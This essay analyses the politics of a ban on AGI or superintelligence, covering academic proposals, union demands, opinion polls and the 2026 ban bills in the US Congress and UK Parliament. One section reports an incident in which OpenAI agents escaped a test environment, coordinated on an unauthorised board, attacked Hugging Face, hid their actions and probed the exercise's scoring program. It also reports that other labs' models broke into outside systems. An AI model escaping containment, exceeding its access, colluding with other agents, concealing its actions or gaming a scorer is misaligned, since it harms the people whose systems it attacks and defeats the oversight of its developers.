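Other writers expected disasters to turn the public against AI. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientists might never build extremely powerful AI. Governments might ban the research, an outcome the paper calls a "cultural plateau". If somebody did build such AI, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

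They estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each of these fails. In one of their examples, the chance of a scientific barrier is 5 per cent, of a ban 30 per cent, of harmless goals 20 per cent and of reliable oversight 10 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48 per cent. If a better campaign doubled the chance of a ban to 60 per cent, that chance would fall to about 27 per cent. The figures are only illustrations, but they show why people who are pessimistic about technical safety care so much about the politics of a ban.

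Cappelen and colleagues also say that the line would be fuzzy if a ban allowed current systems but forbade AGI. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, and a ban on programming languages would go further still, but each would require giving up far more.

They also doubt that governments would act without a shock. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying the case for danger is still "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". An accident might change that if it was large enough, an AI system had clearly caused it, and the developer couldn't fix the fault with a small adjustment. Larger accidents would persuade more people but are less likely. An accident could also help rival countries agree by drawing their attention to the same dangerous ability.

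Safety work could make a ban less likely by preventing the accident that would prompt one. Suppose that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. The public stays calm, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident, if one happens, leads to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let the city be destroyed. Accident leveraging could include blaming the whole industry and not just one careless company.

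Their historical evidence is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster helped end airship travel, and the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States. But they acknowledge that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and no country has banned either.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that a regulator who goes easy on AI companies in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban would be using the victims as a mere means to protect other people. On some moral views, a regulator who was lax for the sake of economic growth would not be using them in that way, even if the same people were hurt. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they support neither causing accidents nor standing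 by while they happen.

### Sterri and Skjelbred: let automation hurt first

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, agree that humanity may need a long-lasting ban but think accidents are a poor way to get one. They doubt that anyone would be justified in making serious harm more likely in order to gain support for a ban that might never come and might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that this approach would work. Companies would describe a small accident as a glitch, and a huge one might come too late. There might also be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

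Sterri and Skjelbred argue that mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch. When machines replace workers quickly, people need time to find other jobs, and more time if they have to retrain. Some won't retrain because they expect AI to take the new job before they are ready. Sterri and Skjelbred expect enough anger that it could support a political movement. They expect unions, which have far more members than AI safety groups, to coordinate across borders and demand that governments sign and enforce a global ban on frontier AI research. Small businesses and employers' organisations might join if rapid automation threatened to ruin them. The movement would aim to protect jobs, with protection from extinction as a side effect.

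All this depends on how fast automation comes. If it came slowly, new kinds of work would appear, governments would calm people with small concessions, and dismissed workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. People who fear extinction might therefore do better, in the short run, to support faster automation and oppose anything that softens its effects. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and they name job protection, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income as examples of policies to oppose.

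They admit that this is "ethically dubious", but they think it is better than leveraging accidents. They argue that society already lets firms replace workers for profit after basic procedures such as giving notice, because automation has made nearly everyone richer in the long run. But a firm that buys a machine wants lower costs, and would be just as happy if the workers found better jobs the next day. A campaigner who opposes unemployment support to make people angry needs them to suffer. Vredenburgh's objection to using victims as a means applies to that campaigner at least as strongly as to her lax regulator.

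Sterri and Skjelbred then describe how the plan could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Unemployed experts might help terrorists misuse AI. Frightened voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less likely to cooperate on a treaty. Unrest could also raise tensions between states and make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

The two philosophers argue against slowing automation down to avoid these dangers. They say that a coalition is hard to build before workers feel threatened, and that a ban on deploying AI would be weak and temporary. Investors would keep funding research in private while they waited for the ban to end. When it ended, companies would release much stronger systems all at once, causing more unemployment and more danger than a gradual release would.

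They also consider whether the backlash would come too late, because a laboratory could build a dangerous system long before most businesses had adopted AI. They reply that investors won't pay for ever larger models unless earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come before the most dangerous systems. But this conflicts with their argument against a ban on deployment. Such a ban would cut off much of the money for research if investors need early revenue, and if they will wait years for a return, laboratories could build dangerous AI before workers had any reason to revolt.

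Another difficulty is that the plan would have to stay secret, because no union would trust campaigners who had helped to cause the redundancies. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest dividing the work, so that some people speed up automation while others build the coalition, but they leave open whether the plan could work without becoming public. They have also published it in an academic journal, which makes it harder to keep secret.

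### Precedents for banning a machine to save jobs

In their *Responses to Critics*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century, only delayed automation. Their best exception is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. They say worries about automation inspired that law.

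The usual history of the New Jersey law is a little different. In 1949 a petrol station owner named Irving Reingold opened a large self-service station and undercut his competitors, who persuaded the legislature to ban self-service as a fire hazard. That version gives some support to the hope that businesses would join workers in opposing a machine. But the law only forbids drivers to use the pump, so anyone could still design a better one.

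Earlier limits on the ribbon loom, which let one person weave many ribbons at once, lasted longer than the Luddite movement. Several European cities restricted the loom, the Holy Roman Emperor forbade it throughout Germany in 1685 and again in 1719, and Saxony didn't openly allow it until 1765. Workers' livelihoods were therefore once reason enough for a ban that covered many states and lasted for decades, but Basel allowed the loom during that time and grew rich on silk ribbons.

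Cappelen and colleagues expect the same problem with AI. If unrest led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China could continue it and gain a lead in economic growth. Unhappy American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. China also has no independent unions, which makes a worldwide labour movement harder to imagine than Sterri and Skjelbred suggest.

Fast automation might also make a ban harder to pass, because removing AI becomes expensive once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. Cappelen and colleagues don't know whether this would outweigh the extra public anger. This expense would probably matter less for a ban that stopped new systems but left existing ones running, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would.

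### What unions have asked for

American union leaders have become hostile to the AI industry. In April 2026 several of them joined Senator Bernie Sanders at a press conference (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous". Sanders made the labour argument directly, saying that the richest people on Earth wanted to replace human workers.

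The unions' demands are more modest than their language. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, complained that a few billionaires want all the profits and said the working class must get its fair share. A union that wants a share of the profits from AI has some reason to let companies earn them. The table includes two contracts that unions won by striking, because they show what members were willing to give up pay to get.

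| Who | What they asked for or won | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America, 2023 contract | Studios may not require writers to use AI | Use of AI in scriptwriting |
| East coast dockworkers, 2025 contract | No fully automated port equipment | Use of machines at the ports |
| Teamsters | A safety driver in robotaxis | Use of self-driving cars |
| United Auto Workers | A 32-hour working week | Working hours |
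| Unions and allies in a 2026 letter to Congress | Guardrails on AI at work, with states free to go further | Employers' use of AI |
| Sanders, with support from labour leaders | A halt to new AI data centres while policymakers study their effects | Computing power |

None of these would make it illegal to build a machine that replaces human labour. The halt to data centres comes closest, because it would limit the computing power available for training.

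The letter to Congress is the best guide to what organised labour as a whole wants, because its signatories include the AFL-CIO and the main unions for service, communications, food and government workers. In the text, given in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the signatories worry about discrimination, privacy and economic security, and praise bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better employment statistics. They want federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. They don't ask Congress to stop any kind of research.

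By 7 May the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had signed the letter. So the two movements are allied, but on that occasion the campaigners for a ban backed the unions' demands, rather than the unions backing a ban.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA moved some way towards a ban by endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, carers and companions, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles".

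Evangelical leaders, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the businessman Richard Branson and the economists Daron Acemoğlu and David Autor, known for their work on automation, also signed. Geoffrey Miller signed, as did Mark Gubrud, who gave an early definition of AGI in 1997. This is close to the coalition one would expect if the labour argument is right.

The new language doesn't explain all of it, though. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice had already signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which mentioned economic obsolescence as only one of several concerns. The warning about replacement may have helped attract the labour organisations, but there is no way to tell whether they would have signed without it. Several large unions that signed the letter to Congress, including those for service, communications and government workers, did not endorse the declaration. Neither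 did the AFL-CIO itself, although its Tech Institute did.

The declaration also doesn't propose to ban the machine its preamble describes. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The 2025 statement was slightly stricter, requiring agreement that the work *will* be done safely. Another principle would forbid systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. On jobs, the signatories ask only that the benefits of AI be shared broadly and that decisions about how it transforms work have democratic support.

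Suppose Lantern built a system that did every office job as well as an average employee, at a tenth of the cost, but could do nothing on the forbidden list. Its developers could sell it without breaking either prohibition, and the "race to replace" would be over. The declaration therefore recruits supporters through fear of replacement but asks for a ban that might not save their jobs. A union member who noticed this might feel misled. But people who sign such documents rarely agree with every line, and the Future of Life Institute's copy says only that signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles.

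### Sanders, Bannon and the Hugging Face attack

Sanders is a socialist and Bannon was Donald Trump's chief strategist, yet both oppose new AI data centres, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out. Neither had to persuade the other, because each had his own reason. Sanders objects to billionaires who would profit from replacing workers, and Bannon fears that people without work would come to depend on handouts. A data centre is also an easy target for such an alliance, because people can recognise one and oppose it without having to define AGI.

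But when Sanders asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026, he relied mainly on a different argument. He said it was irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their own leaders admitted to losing control of the technology. He also cited an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they were doing.

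This fits Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's theory better than Sterri and Skjelbred's. The politician best placed to use the labour argument had used it in April to call for a halt to data centres, but he cited an accident when he argued for a ban on the technology itself. The attack killed nobody, AI systems had clearly carried it out, and OpenAI could still describe it as a containment failure that better engineering would prevent. The attack led to a bill within two months, which is faster than either group might have expected, though a bill is far short of a ban. One senator's choice of argument is weak evidence, and he may have used whatever was in the news.

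### What has happened to jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred say that widespread automation is "arguably already underway" and cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The economists studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. In the paper's first version, from August 2025, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other jobs.

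Their update of August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment in that group 19 per cent below that of its peers. This doesn't mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs, because the gap also depends on how employment changed among the peers. If employment among the peers had risen from 100 to 105, for example, a 19 per cent gap would mean that employment in the exposed group had fallen from 100 to about 85. Part of the gap can also come from firms hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

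Other economists have found very little effect on jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and they ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. In October 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet. Both studies cover weaker models than those now on sale.

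These results conflict less than they seem, because a large effect on a small group barely shows in a national total. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the Stanford sample. If one in five of them had one of the most exposed jobs, a 19 per cent shortfall among that fifth would equal about 0.3 per cent of all employment, which is not widespread displacement, as the update's title also concludes.

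Young people who can't find work are also unlikely to start a labour uprising. About 4 per cent of employed Americans aged 16 to 24 belong to a union, and a graduate who hasn't been hired has no workplace to strike at and may never learn that AI was the reason. Sterri and Skjelbred feared that gradual job losses would leave workers isolated and inclined to blame themselves. The evidence so far looks more like such gradual losses than the sudden shock they were counting on.

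They allow that expected job losses may also mobilise people, and those expectations have far exceeded the losses seen in the data. Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years, according to The Strategist, and Sanders told the press conference in April that millions of drivers were very likely to lose their jobs within a decade unless people reacted. Such forecasts can win the campaign support long before any redundancies, but they will harm it if the redundancies don't happen, whereas a warning about extinction has no obvious date on which voters can declare it false.

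### What could break the coalition

The most obvious threat to a coalition for a ban is that a government could offer displaced workers a basic income, which people who disliked their jobs might gladly accept. The Strategist describes a possible "golden age" in which AI provides all goods and services and people find meaning elsewhere. If AGI would make the economy as rich as its developers claim, governments could afford generous payments, and a coalition that had asked only for economic security would have what it wanted.

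Paying every American adult $30,000 a year, however, would cost about $8 trillion, more than the federal government spent on everything in 2025. The government could probably afford this only after AI had greatly enlarged the economy, so workers would have to give up their jobs first and trust it to pay them later, when they could no longer threaten to strike. Some members of the coalition, probably including Bannon, would refuse the money on principle. Others already want something close to it, including Fain, who wants a 32-hour week. An offer of income support could therefore divide the left of the coalition from the right.

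Many workers may also prefer limits on use to limits on research, as the union demands suggest. A rule that keeps a human driver in every lorry protects drivers now, and they can see whether employers obey it, whereas a ban on research protects them from a machine that doesn't exist yet. Supporters of a research ban can reply that limits on use won't last once the machine is good enough, because a company that obeys them will lose to a foreign competitor that doesn't. That prediction is reasonable, but a union leader who faces re-election next year will usually choose the rule that keeps drivers in lorries.

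About four in ten American adults have no paid job, because they are retired, studying, ill or caring for someone. They would all benefit if AGI made goods cheaper, and a pensioner with cancer may care more about a new drug than about a stranger's job. Campaigners for a ban reply that narrow tools can deliver much of this, as AlphaFold has in biology, but nobody knows how much medicine would lose without general systems. Consumers also tend to organise less well than workers, because each consumer gains a little while a worker can lose a whole salary. That imbalance has protected many industries from cheap imports, usually through tariffs and quotas, which did not stop foreign factories from improving.

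Talking about jobs may also drive away existing supporters of the campaign. Dean Ball feared that union representatives on a safety panel would block useful models, and a campaign openly meant to save jobs would confirm that fear. Some of the soldiers and conservatives who signed the 2025 statement for national security reasons might agree with him.

The hardest problem with the labour framing would arise after a ban passed. If Congress banned AGI because of unemployment, and ten years later employers couldn't find enough nurses, the reason for the ban would be gone, but a superintelligence would be as dangerous as before. Something similar happened with alcohol, which the United States banned in 1920 and made legal again in 1933, during the Depression, though drinking was no safer than before. Supporters of repeal had promised that legal breweries would bring jobs and tax revenue.

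A ban can also outlive its original purpose, as New Jersey's law on petrol pumps has for more than 75 years. Legislators could make an AGI ban more likely to do so by requiring proof of safety, as well as full employment, before anyone lifts it. But it costs New Jersey very little to keep its law, while the pressure to lift an AGI ban would grow each time better methods made AGI cheaper to build.

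Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a labour movement defending a ban could also stigmatise research into making AI safe, because success would bring back the machines that take people's jobs. They hope unions would learn to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. If unions didn't, the ban could last for decades without anyone getting closer to knowing when it would be safe to lift it.

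## 2025 and 2026: what opinion polls show about support for a ban

Opinion polls are a more direct guide to how the public would react to a ban than the choices of unions or senators, who may back an AI law for reasons most voters don't share. Since 2023, pollsters in Britain and the United States have repeatedly found majorities against building AI that is smarter than people. But support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives respondents are offered. In one American survey, 63 per cent preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred it to compulsory safety standards.

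### Britain

On 16 and 17 January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60 per cent supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. Support was higher for banning some precursor capabilities, at 63 per cent for AI that can improve itself repeatedly and 75 per cent for AI that can break out of its environment. The last figure is encouraging for Katalina Hernandez's proposal to ban dangerous abilities instead of AGI.

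The largest majority, 87 per cent, supported a measure short of a ban. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, describes it as a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. If no developer could prove this, the law would keep new systems off the market, but a company could still build one and use it in-house. ControlAI describes the same result as support for "a safety regime for AI development", which could mean something much milder.

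*Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (ControlAI, 2023) reports the same 60 per cent from October 2023, when YouGov asked about an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. A treaty isn't the same as a national law, but these polls show no sign that opinion changed much in those 15 months, even though chatbots improved a great deal.

Some of these people may object to AI in general rather than to AGI. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a 2026 YouGov survey in which 42 per cent of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. Campaigners often promise that a ban would leave useful tools alone, but many of their potential supporters would get rid of those tools too.

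### The Future of Life Institute's American poll

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before it launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It gave them short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", which correspond roughly to AGI and superintelligence. Three results from Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) became well known:

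- 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
- 73 per cent wanted slow, heavily regulated development of AI.
- 5 per cent wanted companies to develop advanced AI "as quickly as possible".

The 64 per cent combines the 30 per cent of respondents who said "never" with the 34 per cent who would accept superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, according to Transformer. Both groups would presumably support a halt today, but they would disagree about when to end it. The institute's statement makes strong public support a condition for lifting the ban, which could be hard to meet if nearly a third of adults would still be opposed after scientists were satisfied.

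Max Tegmark drew a much stronger conclusion from the 5 per cent figure, saying in Hardin's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95 per cent is everyone who did not ask for the fastest possible development. If 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built and 5 per cent wanted it as soon as possible, about 31 per cent gave some other answer, and Tegmark counted all of them as opposed to a race.

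The poll also allows a comparison between AGI and superintelligence within a single sample. For expert-level AI, 17 per cent said "never" and 40 per cent wanted a halt until it is proven safe and controllable, a total of 57 per cent. Support for some kind of ban was only seven points lower than for superhuman AI, although the share who wanted a permanent ban was nearly halved. Naming superintelligence probably won the institute less additional public support than it might have expected, even if the choice helped it to recruit scientists.

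Forty-nine per cent of the respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five, so support for a ban probably does not come only from people who consider such a machine science fiction.

### Before and after July 2026

Polls taken after the July attack on Hugging Face and Sanders' September proposal mostly don't show a surge in support for a ban.

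The best evidence comes from Quinnipiac University, which polled Americans about AI in March and again for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. In the later poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters call "little changed" since March. However, that question isn't about a ban, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't affect most people's daily lives.

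Polls before and after July found that nearly two-thirds of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. The share was 63 per cent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64 per cent in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the later poll chose one of its three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share was about 75 per cent in February and 65 per cent in October.

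Opposition to superintelligence itself looks steady over a longer period. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63 per cent of 1,118 Americans said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, in a September 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. In late September 2026 the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and 58 per cent opposed companies building it, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The five-point drop may mean nothing, because the polls sampled different groups and opposing what companies do is not quite the same as wanting a law against it.

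The most favourable result for a ban came from the polling firm Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, published within about a week of the announcement, reports that 68 per cent supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it, with support at 72 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among Republicans. The poll doesn't measure support for a permanent ban alone, because the proposal combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and anyone who wanted only one had to accept or reject both.

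None of these polls asked the same question about a ban before and after July, so they could have missed a shift of a few points, but the figures make a large shift unlikely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne hope that accidents will lead to bans. This accident seems to have influenced politicians more than the public, perhaps because so many people were already worried.

### How the question changes the answer

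The AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 is the most useful one for studying the effect of wording. In most of its policy questions, respondents had to choose between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results for the most advanced systems:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
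|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Compulsory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The ban would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of rules more than they were asking for a ban. That is probably right for many of them, but the survey made the standards attractive by promising guardrails that would prevent AI from evading human control or helping people make biological weapons. Supporters of a ban want one because they think nobody knows how to write a standard that would keep AI under human control. A voter who believed them would have had much less reason to choose standards.

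In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This sounds like the conditional ban that only 21 per cent chose over standards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 per cent must have agreed with that statement and also preferred standards to a ban (82 + 66 − 100). They may have thought of a demonstration of control as one of the standards, as Tegmark did when he argued for approving AI the way regulators approve medicines. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody offers an alternative.

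The next table compares the main results by what the pollster proposed to stop, and for how long.

| What respondents supported | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never developing expert-level AI | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 17% |
| Never developing superhuman AI | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 30% |
| No expert-level AI until proven safe, or never | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 57% |
| No superhuman AI until proven safe, or never | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |
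| Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | 60% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |
| A pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, via Common Dreams, September 2026 | 68% |
| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |

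The last row looks out of place because Quinnipiac offered four answers. Another 47 per cent chose to slow development down, 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent wanted to go faster, according to elbalad.news. Many of the people who chose to slow down might have supported a stop if the only alternative had been to carry on. In YouGov's September survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News, Americans also wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

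Most Americans therefore seem to want AI companies to slow down and prove that their systems are safe. Perhaps 20 to 30 per cent choose a halt when a poll also offers a milder option. A conditional ban can still win a majority if voters see it as a safety requirement.

### Jobs or extinction

None of these polls included a question about banning a machine that replaces human workers in general, so they can't show whether such a ban would win more support than a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners sometimes write as though they could. When ControlAI released its British results, its director, Andrea Miotti, told Perrigo that the public wants "systems that help them, not systems that replace them", but the ban in that poll was on AI smarter than humans.

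King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that six in ten people in Britain expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey of Americans from March 2026, in which almost 75 per cent wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI and 66 per cent agreed that development needs to slow down. But the government could act to prevent job losses without banning research.

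In the October poll that the Los Angeles Times reports, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A campaign about jobs would therefore have little obvious advantage over one about loss of control among the public as a whole. It might still reach different people, or make the same people more willing to act.

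Only an experiment could show which argument persuades people to support a ban. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about job losses, extinction or neither, then ask everyone the same question about a ban. The groups would have to be large, because even with 1,000 people in each and support near 60 per cent, a difference of less than about four points could easily be chance.

Two published experiments come close. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, so campaigners can apparently use both arguments without one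 weakening the other. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and a person can be very concerned about AI and still prefer standards to a ban.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, also political scientists, tested forecasts instead, telling groups of Americans that AI able to transform the economy would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. This had little effect on support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. The result is discouraging for a campaign that relies on predictions of job losses. However, people might react differently to actually losing a job, and the policies were meant to help workers live with automation, not to stop it.

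The AI Policy Institute's polling on data centres poses another problem for the labour argument. Asked to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative included guardrails. These covered safety, security and transparency as well as job protections such as retraining, so the poll doesn't show how much of the 19-point fall was due to jobs. Still, the fall suggests that a government could win over many potential supporters of a ban by offering them protection instead.

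### Costs, sponsors and votes

Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". The 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute presented five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China, and Vox reports that most respondents rejected each one. But 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents also thought it important to keep competing with China in AI, according to elbalad.news.

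A slower industry is also a vague drawback. A pollster could ask whether people would still support a ban if it delayed a cancer drug by ten years, or if their pension fund lost a tenth of its value because AI shares fell. Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI, according to CBS News, so opponents of a ban would surely talk about medicine. The AI Policy Institute included objections in its questions, but reading a one-sentence objection is very different from seeing months of advertising against a ban.

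ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both want a ban on superintelligence, and each paid for a poll in which a majority agreed. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, their order and the headline figures. Hiring YouGov protects against a badly chosen sample but not against questions worded to favour the sponsor. The same caution applies to the AI Policy Institute's report, which favours compulsory standards and presents them as the clear winner. No campaign group was behind the Quinnipiac and CBS News polls, which found less support for a complete stop. But those polls also offered respondents a slower pace as an alternative, so sponsorship may not explain the difference.

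Independent pollsters and campaign groups can also disagree about whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The October poll for the Associated Press found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions and samples differed, since the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of research on public attitudes, warns that results depend heavily on how researchers frame questions, whom they sample and when.

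A politician also needs to know how many people would change their vote over a ban. In a national survey of 1,100 likely voters on 19 and 20 July 2026, 28 per cent named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27 per cent the economy, 16 per cent immigration and 13 per cent healthcare, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). That left at most 16 per cent for AI and all other issues. Priorities can change fast. Threats to democracy had gained ten points in a month, and 74 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. But a senator who votes against a ban that 68 per cent of voters support may lose very few votes if most of those voters choose a candidate based on other issues, such as food prices.

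## September 2026: ban bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it about three weeks later. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. Both bills would punish attempts to build superintelligence with prison. The US bill defines superintelligence mainly by comparing a machine with people, while the UK bill defines it by what a machine could do to the British state.

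### The escaped agents

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In July more than a thousand of them got out, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Axios reports that the agents were looking for answers to the assignment OpenAI had given them, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked.

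Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, and a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Nobody had told these systems to attack outsiders, so the incidents supported the claim that developers can't fully control what they build. They were weaker evidence for banning superintelligence in particular, because the agents weren't even AGI by most definitions and did their damage with one skill. A cautious legislator might have restricted that skill, or the way companies test for it. Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence and several dangerous abilities together.

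They also presented the bill as holding companies to their own promises. In their press release of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they quoted commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and said none of the three had taken "meaningful steps" to honour them. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could also decide when to resume training.

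The campaign group ControlAI had a full draft of the British bill by May, written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The July incidents therefore don't explain the bill, though they probably brought it more attention.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office defined superintelligence in two ways in its one-page summary of 3 September. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes "overthrowing or undermining" the American government.

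The first test covers human-level AGI, because a machine can meet it by matching people across a broad range of mental work, without being better than them at anything. Suppose a system does 40 out of 100 kinds of mental work as well as a person, including law, accounting, translation and programming, and fails at the other 60. Forty kinds is arguably a broad range, so the system would count as superintelligent under this test. An AGI in the common sense, which would match people at nearly all 100, would clearly qualify.

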